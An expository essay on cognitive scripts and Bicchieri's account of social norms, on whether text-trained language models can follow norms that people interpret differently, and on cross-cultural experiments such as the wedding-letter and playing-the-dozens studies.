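# Whether AI systems can follow social norms that people interpret differently

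## What scripts and social norms are, and how people disagree about them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. This collection includes novels, advice columns and forum arguments, so the models learn a good deal about how people usually behave, such as that diners pay before they leave and guests thank their hosts. People use similar knowledge at a dinner or a visit to the doctor. But they do not all have the same knowledge, and people who agree about what usually happens can still disagree about what is acceptable. A model that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf will encounter such disagreements. Whether it can handle them depends partly on what they are about. Two concepts help to identify this, the script from cognitive science and the social norm from philosophy and social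 science.

### The restaurant script

In the 1970s, Yale researchers Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand simple stories, which is difficult because stories leave most things out. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves, every reader knows that he ate the lasagna, although no sentence mentions eating. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts to account for this knowledge. A script is a person's knowledge of the usual sequence of events in a familiar situation, including its roles, objects and starting conditions. A role is a position in the script, such as guest or waiter, with its own expected actions.

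The standard example of a script is the restaurant script, which Schank and Abelson developed in a 1977 book. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) adapted it as follows.

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1, entering | The customer comes in, looks for a table, sits down |
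| Scene 2, ordering | The customer reads the menu, signals the waitress and orders; she takes the order to the cook, who prepares the food |
| Scene 3, eating | The cook hands over the food, the waitress brings it, the customer eats |
| Scene 4, exiting | The waitress brings the bill; the customer tips her, pays the cashier and leaves |
| Results | The customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

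Each action in the script makes the next one possible, so the script is a causal chain. A reader of the story about John treats him as the customer and the lasagna as the food, and fills in the rest from memory. If John later turns up with tomato stains on his shirt, the reader can guess how they got there. SAM, a program from the Yale group, did something similar. Given a story in which John sat down in a restaurant, got mad and left, with no mention of a waiter, it produced a longer version in which no waiter had come to his table.

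Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, describes a script as a set of paths that meet at a few crucial points. For restaurants, he takes these to be eating and paying. Nearly everything else can vary, such as whether the customer orders from a waiter or picks up food at a counter, and whether they pay the waitress or the cashier. Bower and colleagues instead treat a routine activity as a fuzzy concept, with many characteristic features but few, if any, that every instance must have. They point out that someone can be "in the restaurant script" without eating.

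A track is a variant of a script, made up of variations that regularly occur together. In the fast-food track of the restaurant script, customers find their own seats, no waiter comes, and they pay before eating. The formal-dining track has more staff, more courses and a wine list. A customer who sits down in a burger bar and waits for someone to bring the menu is correctly following the restaurant script but has chosen the wrong track.

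Script theory allowed for differences between people from the beginning. According to Schank, someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one, although knowing other games will help. He also said that a script takes the point of view of one role, so a waiter's restaurant script differs from a customer's. Bower and colleagues assume that each person learns hundreds of cultural stereotypes, along with personal variations. They found wide agreement when they collected scripts, but their subjects were Stanford undergraduates, whom they call a homogeneous group. SAM's scripts were limited to what middle-class Americans commonly understood to happen.

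### Social norms

A person can know what usually happens in a situation without knowing what others would mind. Most restaurant customers read the menu before they order, but nobody takes offence if someone orders without looking at it. In the United States, however, people do mind if a customer leaves without tipping.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes this difference precise in *Diagnosing Norms* (2017), which defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that most people who matter here follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that most of those people think one should follow it. The people who matter are the person's reference network, and they need not be nearby or even well understood. Bicchieri's example is the television series *The Sopranos*, whose characters model much of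 their conduct on what they wrongly believe is customary in Italy.

An earlier and more formal version appears in Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who

1. know that R exists and applies to situations of type S, and
2. prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) they believe enough of P follows it and (b) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it. For some people (b) is not sufficient, and they must also believe that others may reward or punish them.

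These are the rule's conditional followers. The population follows R only if enough of them believe that the conditions in (2) hold. A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone follows it, and it can exist in one population but not another. No fixed number counts as enough, because each person has their own threshold. Two people with the same information may decide differently because one of them needs to see more conformity first. People can also disagree about whether a situation counts as S, as when two people accept the same rule about dinner parties but disagree about whether tonight's gathering is one.

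The conditions separate social norms from habits, laws and moral rules. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, because most people would continue even if everyone else stopped. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit rule, established by the state, that specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is. Social norms are often unspoken, and any penalties range from gossip to ostracism. Moral rules are harder to separate from social norms, because some people follow a rule of fairness only as long as others do, while some follow it regardless. Bicchieri looks at which excuses people accept. That others break the rule too is a reasonable defence for not paying one's dues, but not for killing prisoners.

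Bicchieri uses "preference" to mean what a person would choose all things considered, which may differ from what the person likes. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla in this sense. In the same way, people can prefer to follow a norm they dislike. When private conviction and normative expectation conflict, Bicchieri predicts that the expectation will guide behaviour. The extreme case is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group dislike a rule, but each sees the others obeying it and concludes that they approve. Researchers who asked such a group "do you approve of this?" and "do most people here approve of this?" would get opposite answers. Neither set of answers would be a data error, and a language model could match one while missing the other entirely.

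Table manners fit the 2006 definition poorly because it restricts S to mixed-motive situations, in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and get only their third-best outcome. If a norm of cooperation exists and each player expects the other to follow it, cheating a cooperator brings disapproval, and mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome for both. Two outcomes are then stable, one where everybody follows the norm and one where nobody does, and expectations determine which occurs. By contrast, nobody is tempted to cheat when putting the fork to the left of the plate. *Diagnosing Norms* therefore classifies etiquette as a descriptive norm, which people follow because of empirical expectations alone.

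But the same chapter allows that a practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another. Helping to clear a table takes some effort, and in many homes people think less of a guest who never offers, so it can meet the two conditions on expectations even if it fits the game poorly. Other writers use the word "norm" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Researchers who ask people only how appropriate an act is are studying norms in this wider sense, because the answers don't directly show what the respondents expect of one another.

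Bicchieri and McNally argue in *Shrieking Sirens* (2018) that the expectations behind a social norm are grounded in particular scripts. If so, people with different scripts can come to disagree about right and wrong without anyone noticing that the disagreement started with the scripts.

### A guest clears the plates

Suppose that at a dinner in a private house, a guest named Nadia gets up after the main course, stacks the plates and carries them to the kitchen. Omar and Ruth each hear about it and give an appropriateness rating, a survey answer that scores how acceptable a behaviour is in a situation. On a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 5 (entirely appropriate), Omar gives 4 and Ruth gives 2.

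Omar and Ruth may be thinking of different scripts. Omar pictures supper among old friends, where whoever sits nearest the plates clears them. Ruth pictures a formal dinner party, where guests leave the table to the host until the coffee is finished. (One could also call these two tracks of a single dinner script, and the disagreement would work the same way.) If each described the evening they had in mind, they might find they agree completely about how guests should behave at both.

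Omar and Ruth might instead share the script but expect different things of a role. Both picture a dinner party with a host and guests, but Omar expects a guest to help, while Ruth expects guests to let the host look after them. To her, a guest in the kitchen is doing the host's job and perhaps hinting that the host is slow. In Bicchieri's terms, they have different expectations about what guests do or about what people think guests should do. Each may well be thinking of a different reference network, starting with the family they grew up in.

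They could also interpret the event the same way but hold different standards. Both believe that guests at such a party normally stay seated and that most hosts would like them to. Omar still gives a 4 because he thinks the breach is small and the intention kind. Ruth gives a 2 because she thinks a guest should respect the host's wishes. Even two people with the same standard may give different ratings because they use the scale differently. For example, one of them may reserve the lowest and highest ratings for outrageous and heroic acts.

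Finally, the description may be too vague about whether the host asked for help, whether anyone was still eating, or whether Nadia is the host's sister. Readers fill in these details much as they fill in John's lasagna, and Omar and Ruth may have filled them in differently. If they had been given the missing facts, they might both have said 4.

This fourfold division is a working way to sort the evidence in the sections that follow, not an established taxonomy. The four sources of disagreement overlap. A vague description often lets two people call up different scripts, and the same pair of ratings can differ for more than one reason. Still, different questions can help tell the sources apart. If vagueness caused the disagreement, adding a detail, such as that the host had asked for help, should bring the ratings closer together. If they stay apart, one can ask Omar and Ruth for what a single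 rating doesn't show: what sort of evening it was, what guests at such an evening usually do, what most people there would think of Nadia, and what they themselves think of her.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. *Diagnosing Norms* gives the example of two people who both say that a wife should not commit adultery, one because adulterers get caught and the other because adultery is a betrayal. If detection became impossible, the first might well change her mind, but the second would not.

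### Ratings and models

Most of the evidence about contested norms consists of ratings from many people, which researchers summarise with a few standard statistics. The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings. The standard deviation measures how far the ratings typically lie from the mean. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one.

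Suppose ten people in one town all give Nadia a 3, while in another town five give her a 1 and five give her a 5. The mean is 3 in both towns, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. A researcher comparing the means would find no between-society variation, which is the difference between the average ratings of the two places. But the towns differ greatly in within-society disagreement, which is the spread of answers among members of one society. A model that predicts 3 for both towns gets both averages right, even though nobody in the second town gave that answer. Correlation can also hide errors, because a model whose estimates are exactly one point too high for every behaviour still correlates perfectly with the human averages.

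A language model acquires any knowledge it has of scripts and norms in stages. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model might continue "when the meal was over, the guest got up and" with "thanked" in some proportion of cases and "began" in others. These proportions reflect what people wrote, which differs somewhat from what people do, since few people write about uneventful dinners. Developers later train the model on human feedback. People compare or score its answers, developers usually train a second model to predict those judgments, and they adjust the first model towards answers that score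 well. Many developers now also use feedback from other AI models and train on tasks with checkable answers. Feedback does much to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it rewards the answers that raters liked best. If six raters in ten would have Nadia stay in her chair, a model can score well by always recommending that, and the basic procedure doesn't require it to keep track of what the other four would prefer.

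## Theories of whether learning typical behaviour is enough

A language model learns from text what usually comes next. Whether that could be enough to follow a social norm depends partly on how people follow norms, which theorists disagree about. Bicchieri and McNally think people rely on beliefs about one another. According to a more recent theory, people act much as a language model writes, by continuing familiar patterns. These are theories about people, not tests of models, but each has consequences for what a system trained on text could learn.

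### From a cue to a norm

In Bicchieri and McNally's account, a norm affects behaviour only once a person has recognised the kind of situation it belongs to. For example, someone who arrives at a house and sees candles on the table and another guest holding a bottle of wine categorises the evening as a dinner party. That category activates a script, which brings expectations such as that guests will wait for the host before they start eating, and that the others at the table think guests should wait. A newcomer who prefers to follow the rule when those expectations hold then waits. If the newcomer had seen paper plates and a barbecue instead, they might have started eating straight away and seen nothing wrong with it.

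On this account, scripts and norms are also part of a network of linked ideas. Activation spreads along the links, so thinking of one item makes related items easier to call to mind. Bicchieri and McNally cite a 2003 experiment in which Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis showed people a picture of a library. Those who expected to visit the library afterwards spoke more quietly, although nobody had asked them to.

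A name can have the same effect as a picture. In a 2004 study that the essay also cites, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross found that people cooperated much more often in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one with identical payoffs called the "Wall Street Game". But a name only has this effect on people who know the script it refers to. Lee Cronk (2007) had Maasai men in Kenya play a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to send back. When he told them it was an *osotua* game, after a Maasai relationship built on gifts to people in need, both players sent less. American students would presumably not have understood the word.

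A system trained on text could plausibly learn the early steps of this process. Stories about dinner parties mention the candles and wine, then describe what the guests did. The last step is harder because the norm depends on what the people in a reference network expect of each other. A system could know the dinner-party script perfectly and still misjudge what particular guests would think of someone who started eating early. On this account, such a system should do well where the cues are clear and everyone has the same script. It should have more trouble where two groups attach different scripts to the same cue, or where people's conduct differs from their expectations.

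### People as pattern completers

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, start from a different picture of the mind. The team, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, model a person as an actor with something like a language model in their head. The actor predicts what the person would do next, and that prediction becomes the action. In social situations the actor usually works through three questions, which the theory takes over from earlier work on organisations:

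1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How do people like me behave in such situations?

Each answer becomes part of the context for the next question. (The theory doesn't require that people literally ask themselves these things.)

In the paper's example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples. Given this context, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that apples are forbidden, she is even less likely to eat one, and she would recall this in many other situations involving apples. If the banana were replaced with a plate, Alice would not need to remember that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the network's weights, the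 internal numbers set during training.

The theory divides norms into explicit and implicit ones in the same way. People can state explicit norms in words, and these norms work by entering the context, as the apple ban does. Implicit norms, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation, are stored in the weights. People apply them without being able to state them, and they change through repetition rather than argument. When the two conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect the implicit norm to prevail. If language models work the same way, telling one about a local custom may not be enough to overcome a habit it has learned from millions of documents.

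Sanctions separate a norm from a convention. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and it becomes a norm when people also conventionally approve of those who follow it or disapprove of those who don't. A sanction in this theory is information that changes which action is more probable. Suppose a dinner guest has a probability of 0.6 of letting her host pay and 0.4 of offering to split the bill. She then hears her aunt call a cousin a freeloader for never offering, and the two probabilities swap. The guest has learned what guests should do, even though her aunt hasn't punished her, or even the cousin if he wasn't there. Newcomers learn a group's norms largely by observing such episodes.

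Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic about learning norms from text than Bicchieri and McNally's account would suggest. They assume that a language model trained on enough of a culture's writing is generally a good proxy for what the culture's members have in common, when the question doesn't depend on individual memories. They add that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about men, women and authority from one trained on text from 2025.

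### Beliefs about other people

The two accounts disagree about whether following a norm requires representing other people's expectations separately. Bicchieri treats empirical and normative expectations as distinct beliefs, and a person can revise one while keeping the other. Leibo and colleagues treat remembered sanctions and the observed or expected actions of others as part of the context, along with everything else the person has noticed. Their theory has no separate component for beliefs about what others believe.

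Some evidence favours separating people's own views from their beliefs about what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A single figure for "what landlords accept" would misstate either their own willingness or their beliefs about other landlords. The entry also reports 1969 research on racial discrimination, in which people's behaviour depended mainly on what they believed society said they should do, and less on what they personally thought right.

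A pattern completer can partly handle the landlord example. It can continue "Would you rent to them?" and "Would other landlords?" differently because they are different contexts. But the theory does not require the two answers to be consistent with each other, or specify which should guide what a landlord does when a couple turns up.

Suppose a guest at a dinner club learns whether the members usually offer to share the bill and whether they think people should. If she treats sharing as a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, she is committed to it only if enough members both offer and think people should. If members usually offer but nobody thinks they should, the norm gives her no reason to offer. A pattern completer might respond the same way if people do so in the text it learned from, or it might just copy the majority. Bicchieri's account therefore makes a definite prediction here, while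 the pattern-completion theory's prediction depends on the text. Leibo and colleagues count it as an advantage that they needn't specify anyone's preferences in advance. But they do have to supply a whole culture's writing, and most of the theory's predictions seem to come from that writing.

Other philosophers doubt that people consult beliefs about others as much as Bicchieri thinks. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, argue that once people have acquired a norm, they want to follow it for its own sake and to see others follow it too. Someone who has acquired the rule about offering to pay may follow it with a stranger in a foreign city without knowing what the stranger expects. They accept that Bicchieri's account fits many cases, but they don't think it fits norms in general. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects more broadly to defining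 norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, and uses Bicchieri's theory as the main example.

Researchers haven't settled how people store norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, some propose sentence-like rules, while others propose models that guide skilled action or stored maps of rewards. Some norms may not be represented in individual minds, and may instead emerge from repeated interaction. So the lack of a separate store of beliefs about what people expect doesn't by itself show that a language model can't follow norms. Researchers can still test whether its answers change in the right way when only those expectations change.

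### Frequency is not a norm

None of these theorists thinks that a behaviour is a norm just because it is common. Kelly and Davis appeal to enforcement. If reward and punishment don't help explain why most people do something, it is probably common for some other reason, and people may not care whether anyone does it. People may also strongly object to something that nearly everyone does. For example, a circle of friends might all look at their phones during dinner, although every one of them finds it rude. It would be accurate to predict that the guests will look at their phones, but it would be bad advice to tell a new guest to do the same.

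Bicchieri's definition also allows for norms that hardly anyone follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a people in Uganda, during a famine. Turnbull reported that starving hunters went out alone to avoid sharing what they caught, though later researchers have disputed much of his account. The hunters had no reason to hide unless others expected a share, but someone who counted acts of sharing would have found very few and might have concluded that the Ik had no rule about it.

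Learning typical behaviour from text poses a further problem, because how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often they do it. Writers leave out what they expect readers to fill in. A restaurant review is more likely to mention that the soup was cold than that the reviewer used a spoon, so anyone who took the frequencies in reviews at face value would overestimate how often soup is served cold and underestimate how often people eat it with a spoon.

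These objections defeat the simple view that the most frequent continuation is the norm. They are less damaging to the idea that a system can learn norms from text, because text doesn't only report what people did. It is also full of gossip, complaints, apologies and etiquette columns, which are the sanctions that Leibo and colleagues put at the centre of their theory. People probably write more about the guest who didn't thank the host than about the dozens who did, so text may record disapproval better than ordinary conduct. Text can also contain indirect evidence of steps that people don't write down. For example, the many descriptions of washing plates suggest that plates aren't food, which few people have ever written.

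Frequency can also be good evidence that a norm exists, though it is not itself a norm. The entry on normative cognition describes research suggesting that people learn norms partly by picking up statistical regularities in how members of their group behave. But people can check what they infer against others' reactions, such as a raised eyebrow, while a model learning from text only has the reactions that someone wrote down. This difference matters most for implicit norms. A model may well learn from novels that it is rude to stand too close to someone, but it may not learn what distance is too close, since novelists seldom state it.

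### Who pays for dinner?

Even perfect information about what people expect doesn't give a single answer if they expect different things. Suppose Sam invites Priya to a restaurant and the bill comes to $80. Half the people in their town expect the person who made the invitation to pay the whole bill, and the other half expect an even split.

Half the town expects Sam to pay 50% of the $80 bill, and the other half expects him to pay all of it. The average is 75%, or $60, which nobody expects. If Sam paid $60, the first group would wonder what the extra $20 was for and the second would think him stingy. Yet a forecaster whose penalty is the square of the error in percentage points does best by answering 75. The penalty for that answer is always 625, while the penalty for answering either 50 or 100 is zero half the time and 2,500 the other half, for an average of 1,250.

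A language model assigns probabilities to words, so it does not normally average in this way. After "when the bill came", it might give a probability of 0.52 to continuations in which Sam pays and 0.48 to those in which they split the bill. If the program always picks the likeliest continuation, Sam pays every time, and the custom of nearly half the town never appears. The program can instead draw continuations at random according to their probabilities. Both customs then appear over many conversations, though a user who asks once still sees only one of them.

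The bill also casts doubt on an assumption that Leibo and colleagues make. They write *p*ᵢ(*a* | *c*) for the probability that person *i* takes action *a* in context *c*. They assume that adults who share a culture and a language complete customary situations in much the same way, so the average of *p*ᵢ over everyone can stand in for any one of them. In Sam's town, each person gives a probability of 1 to one custom and 0 to the other, and the average gives each custom one half. This is better than the figure of 75% because it keeps both answers, but it describes someone who is completely undecided, which nobody in the town is.

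Their theory's remedy is to add individual memories to the context, such as the fact that Priya's parents always paid when they invited people. Even so, the theory suits this case less well than it suits queues and handshakes, because it is mainly about how strangers treat each other and counts something as a norm only when a large enough part of the population classifies behaviour in compatible ways. A town divided down the middle may have no norm about restaurant bills, or it may have two, each with its own followers. A related essay that also uses the appropriateness framework, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, fits the town better because it describes societies as patchworks of communities whose norms and values persistently differ.

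Sometimes a little more context would settle the matter. People may have disagreed only because some imagined a birthday treat and others a weekly lunch between colleagues. If so, nearly everyone would agree that Sam should pay if they were told it was Priya's birthday. Sam could also have settled it by saying "my treat" when he invited her.

In other cases, extra facts help with prediction but don't resolve the disagreement. Suppose the people who expect to split the bill all live north of the river, as does Sam, while Priya lives to the south. A model given this information can predict what each of them expects. It still can't determine who is right, because no further fact about the dinner would show that one side of the river has the correct custom. And if people know everything about the evening but differ over what an invitation commits someone to, no description of the evening will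 resolve their disagreement.

A model can still give useful advice. Priya could bring enough money for half the bill and offer it, which either sort of host would take reasonably well. But a model has to consider both customs to suggest this, because neither averaging them nor choosing the most likely continuation would lead to it.

### Several scripts in one model

Defenders of text-trained systems can reply that a model's output may show much less than it has learned. A model that answers "Sam should pay" may also have learned the other custom well. Leibo and colleagues allow that one person can have several scripts that begin the same way and continue differently, and that the context affects which one the person follows.

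Leibo and colleagues illustrate the competition with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the theory, a single network can give substantial probability to both answers. A short continuation tends to produce 10 cents, and a longer one that works through the sums produces 5. Someone who blurts out "10 cents" may therefore be able to find the right answer. The puzzle is about reasoning, but the same point seems to apply to restaurant bills.

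I think it is a good reply as far as it goes.

A single answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a second script for the same situation, because the model may know both and use only one. Testing for the second script requires changing the cues, or asking many times, and seeing whether it ever appears. But this argument only concerns what the model knows. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer does not benefit from a script the model learned but did not use, and training on human feedback may have made the less popular script very hard to bring out.

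Looking at the model's probabilities instead of a single answer helps, but an even split between the two customs can still mean different things. The town might be divided between people with firm and opposite views. Everyone in it might be unsure and answer differently from day to day. Or people might all agree once they knew the occasion. In each case the right probability that Priya expects Sam to pay is 50%. New information should change it differently, as in this simplified version:

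| Why the probability is 50% | After learning that Priya expected her host to pay last month | After learning that it is Priya's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Half the town firmly holds each view | Close to 100% | Still about 50% |
| Everyone is unsure | Still about 50% | Still about 50% |
| People agree once they know the occasion | Still about 50% | Close to 100% |

Information about last month's dinner would make a model's prediction much more confident if the model had learned that two groups have different customs, but the prediction would stay at 50% if the model treated everyone as equally likely to follow either custom.

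## Experiments in which people read the same event differently

People who have different scripts for a situation should differ in ways researchers can measure. They might list different steps when asked what usually happens, remember the same story differently, or give a stranger more or less money in the same game. Psychologists and anthropologists have run experiments of all these kinds since the 1970s. The experiments give good evidence that people have different ideas of what is going on, which is one of the four sources of disagreement between Omar and Ruth. They provide much less evidence about the other three, or about how common such disagreements are.

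### What students list for a restaurant

Bower and colleagues wanted to know whether people from the same culture agree about its scripts. They had 161 Stanford undergraduates list, in order, about 20 things that people generally do in one of five routine situations. Thirty-three of them described eating at a fancy restaurant. Their lists contained 730 actions, including just four that only one student listed. The researchers also split these 33 students in half and counted how many in each half mentioned each action. The two sets of counts had a correlation of .88. The other four activities, which included grocery shopping and visiting a doctor, had correlations between .80 and .87.

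The students agreed less about whether a particular action belonged on the list. Bower and colleagues counted an action as part of the script if at least 25% of the students mentioned it, which gave 25 steps for the restaurant, from opening the door to leaving. Even the most commonly listed actions, such as ordering the meal, eating and paying the bill, appeared on only 55 to 75% of the lists. The students who left out eating presumably knew that people eat in restaurants, but they had about 20 lines to fill and may have found it too obvious to mention. So a step missing from someone's list is weak evidence that it is missing from their script.

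The correlation is also compatible with a lot of disagreement. Suppose half of all Stanford students would list putting a napkin on one's lap, and the other half would never think of it. If researchers split a large class at random, about half the students in each group would mention napkins. The counts would match well even though the students were evenly divided. A high correlation therefore shows that the response distribution, the share of people who gave each answer, is stable within this population, but not that any two students have the same script.

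Some of the agreement came from the study's design. The researchers counted paraphrases as the same answer, and the words "fancy restaurant" specified the kind of restaurant, so nobody had reason to describe queuing at a counter. Agreement also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told students to write a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, the replies varied a lot. Students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, or complained about how long the doctor had kept them waiting. Their answers matched only after the researchers asked for the common actions of a routine stereotype.

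The restaurant list is something like a best case for agreement, because the students were of similar age and education, had the same track in mind, and were trying to be typical. The study can't show whether their parents or students in Delhi would have written the same list. It also doesn't separate norms from habits, since the list includes both leaving a tip and drinking water.

In later experiments in the same paper, students who read stories about routine activities tended to remember actions that the stories had only implied. When a story gave some steps out of order, they tended to recall them in the script's usual order. These mistakes do little harm when the reader and the writer have the same script, because the reader adds roughly what the writer left out, but a reader with a different script should remember a different story.

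### Two weddings and two illnesses

*A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson, 1978) compared readers from India and the United States. Each person read two letters, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding. After each letter, they did an unrelated task to clear their short-term memory, then wrote the letter out as closely as they could.

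Both groups read the letter about their own culture's wedding faster and remembered more of it. When recalling that letter, they added details that fitted the occasion, but they more often distorted the events in the foreign letter, sometimes by turning an unfamiliar custom into a similar one from home.

Both groups read both letters, so the results can't be explained by one letter being harder for everyone. In an earlier experiment, American students remembered a Grimm fairy tale better than an Apache folk tale, but the Apache tale might simply have been harder. Steffensen and Colker (1982) point out in *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language* that other researchers then gave stories with similar structures to Americans and to Vai speakers in Liberia, and found similar patterns of recall in both groups. Each wedding letter was easier for the group that knew the customs,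 so the difficulty must have depended on what the readers already knew.

Steffensen (1981), in *Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension*, gives examples of how Indian and American readers could interpret the same letter differently. The Indian letter mentioned that the marriage "was arranged only a month ago". An Indian reader would understand this as a traditional match. An American might think the couple had planned the wedding in a hurry, and would then be puzzled to read that the groom had asked to see his fiancée beforehand. One Indian participant rewrote the Indian letter as if he were its author, telling a friend how much everyone had enjoyed the wedding, but rewrote the American letter as an outsider, reporting that "Janet is writing the letter to her friend".

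The two groups disagreed mainly because they had different scripts for a wedding. But the letters also left the customs unexplained, because their writers assumed a reader who knew them. Steffensen notes that a letter meant for foreigners would have explained them. With those explanations, the groups would probably have remembered more similar events. The experiment measures understanding and memory, so it can't show whether Indians and Americans who understood a wedding equally well would agree on how the guests should behave.

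Steffensen and Colker used the same design with spoken stories about illness instead of letters about weddings. They read two stories to 15 Aboriginal women at a settlement in northern Australia and 15 American women in adult education classes in Illinois. In one story, a boy falls ill after eating spoiled food. In the other, which a Walbiri man had told to a psychiatrist, the spirit of a sacred site makes a man ill by putting bones into his body. Again, each group remembered more of the story from its own culture, elaborated it more, and distorted the other.

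The Aboriginal women often used a nursing station and found neither story particularly strange, so they seem to have had at least part of a script for Western medicine as well as their own. The American women knew nothing of Aboriginal healing. This difference probably explains why, averaged over both groups, the women recalled about a fifth of the Western story but only about a seventh of the Aboriginal one. Six of the Aboriginal women retold the stories partly in Australian Creole and tended to use a heavier form of it for the Aboriginal story, so the subject also affected their language.

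Both groups were small, and "Aboriginal" is a broad category. The story came from a Walbiri man, while the women at the settlement spoke other languages, such as Ngalkbon and Djauan. A study of differences between societies can also hide differences within one. In the story, several men give blood to the patient, but one Aboriginal woman remembered them taking blood from him, which was the practice at her own settlement. Steffensen and Colker counted this as a trivial error, like remembering Mr Smith as Miss Smith, rather than a cultural distortion, because they had classified the story as belonging to her own culture.

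People's own scripts may affect their memory more as time passes. In later experiments, students from the United States and Mexico misremembered stories about everyday activities in the other country as more like life in their own. In a related experiment published in 1989, people read three such stories, some of which conflicted with their own cultural knowledge. Half an hour or two days later, they filled in missing words in the stories. People recalled less after two days, but they recalled the familiar and unfamiliar stories about equally well, so counting only correct answers would have shown no effect of culture. However, after two days, people who had read an unfamiliar story were much more likely to fill the gaps with details from their own culture.

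### A letter about a school lunch

The wedding-letter experiment compared people from different countries. Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981), in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, looked for similar differences within the United States. They used sounding, or playing the dozens, a game that was played mainly by black boys and teenagers. The players trade insults, often about each other's mothers, in front of an audience that judges who is better. Black and white eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) read a letter in which a boy describes an exchange of insults in the lunch queue. Everyone laughs, more people join in, the boy calls it a riot, and a gym teacher comes to quiet things down.

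The first experiment involved 186 pupils from four schools in Chicago and one in rural Illinois. They summarised the letter in their own words, and two judges classified each summary as describing a fight or a verbal exchange. Far more white pupils than black pupils described a fight. But black pupils were also slightly more likely to describe a fight than a verbal exchange, which the researchers hadn't expected.

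They interviewed 31 pupils in St. Louis and decided that the letter was partly to blame. In the original version, one boy bumps into another and nearly knocks two others down, and the first insult contains a racial slur. Some pupils had taken the scene for a violent confrontation between black and white boys. The researchers removed the bumping, the slur and the words that named the game. They gave the new letter to 105 pupils and later excluded nine for not taking the task seriously. The black pupils went to school in Memphis and the white pupils in rural Illinois. This time the pupils wrote down everything they could remember.

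| Experiment | Pupils | Fight | Verbal exchange | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original letter | Black | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| Original letter | White | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| Revised letter | Black | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Revised letter | White | 22% | 10% | 68% |

Fights became rarer in both groups' accounts, so the bumping and the slur probably caused some of the original disagreement. The comparison isn't exact, because different pupils took part and the task changed. Even with the new letter, no black pupil described a fight, while more than a fifth of the white pupils did. This remaining difference is better evidence that the groups had different scripts.

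The pupils also rated statements that did not appear in the letter, such as that the teacher had to break up the fight, on a scale from 1 (the same as the letter) to 4 (inconsistent with it). On average, black pupils rated the statements about fighting 3.0 and those about joking 2.2. White pupils gave the fighting statements 2.2 and the joking statements 2.8. After learning that white children had taken the letter to be about a fight, one black boy asked, "What's the matter? Can't they read?" When the researchers asked directly, 81% of black pupils and 58% of white pupils thought the boys in the letter were friends.

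Black pupils were more likely to see a game and white pupils a fight, but neither group had an interpretation of its own. About 70% of the written accounts in each group fitted neither description, mostly because they were as ambiguous as the letter itself. The groups also overlapped, since 10% of the white pupils described a verbal exchange. A majority label, which treats the answer most people gave as the correct one, would be "neither" for both groups and would hide the difference in their response distributions.

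The second experiment also cannot show which part of the pupils' background mattered, because the black pupils lived in a southern city and the white pupils in a farming area of the Midwest. In the first experiment, white pupils in Chicago and rural Illinois had rated the statements alike, which makes it less likely that city life explains the difference. The second experiment had no such comparison. Its differences were larger when the researchers looked only at boys, as one would expect if familiarity with the game mattered.

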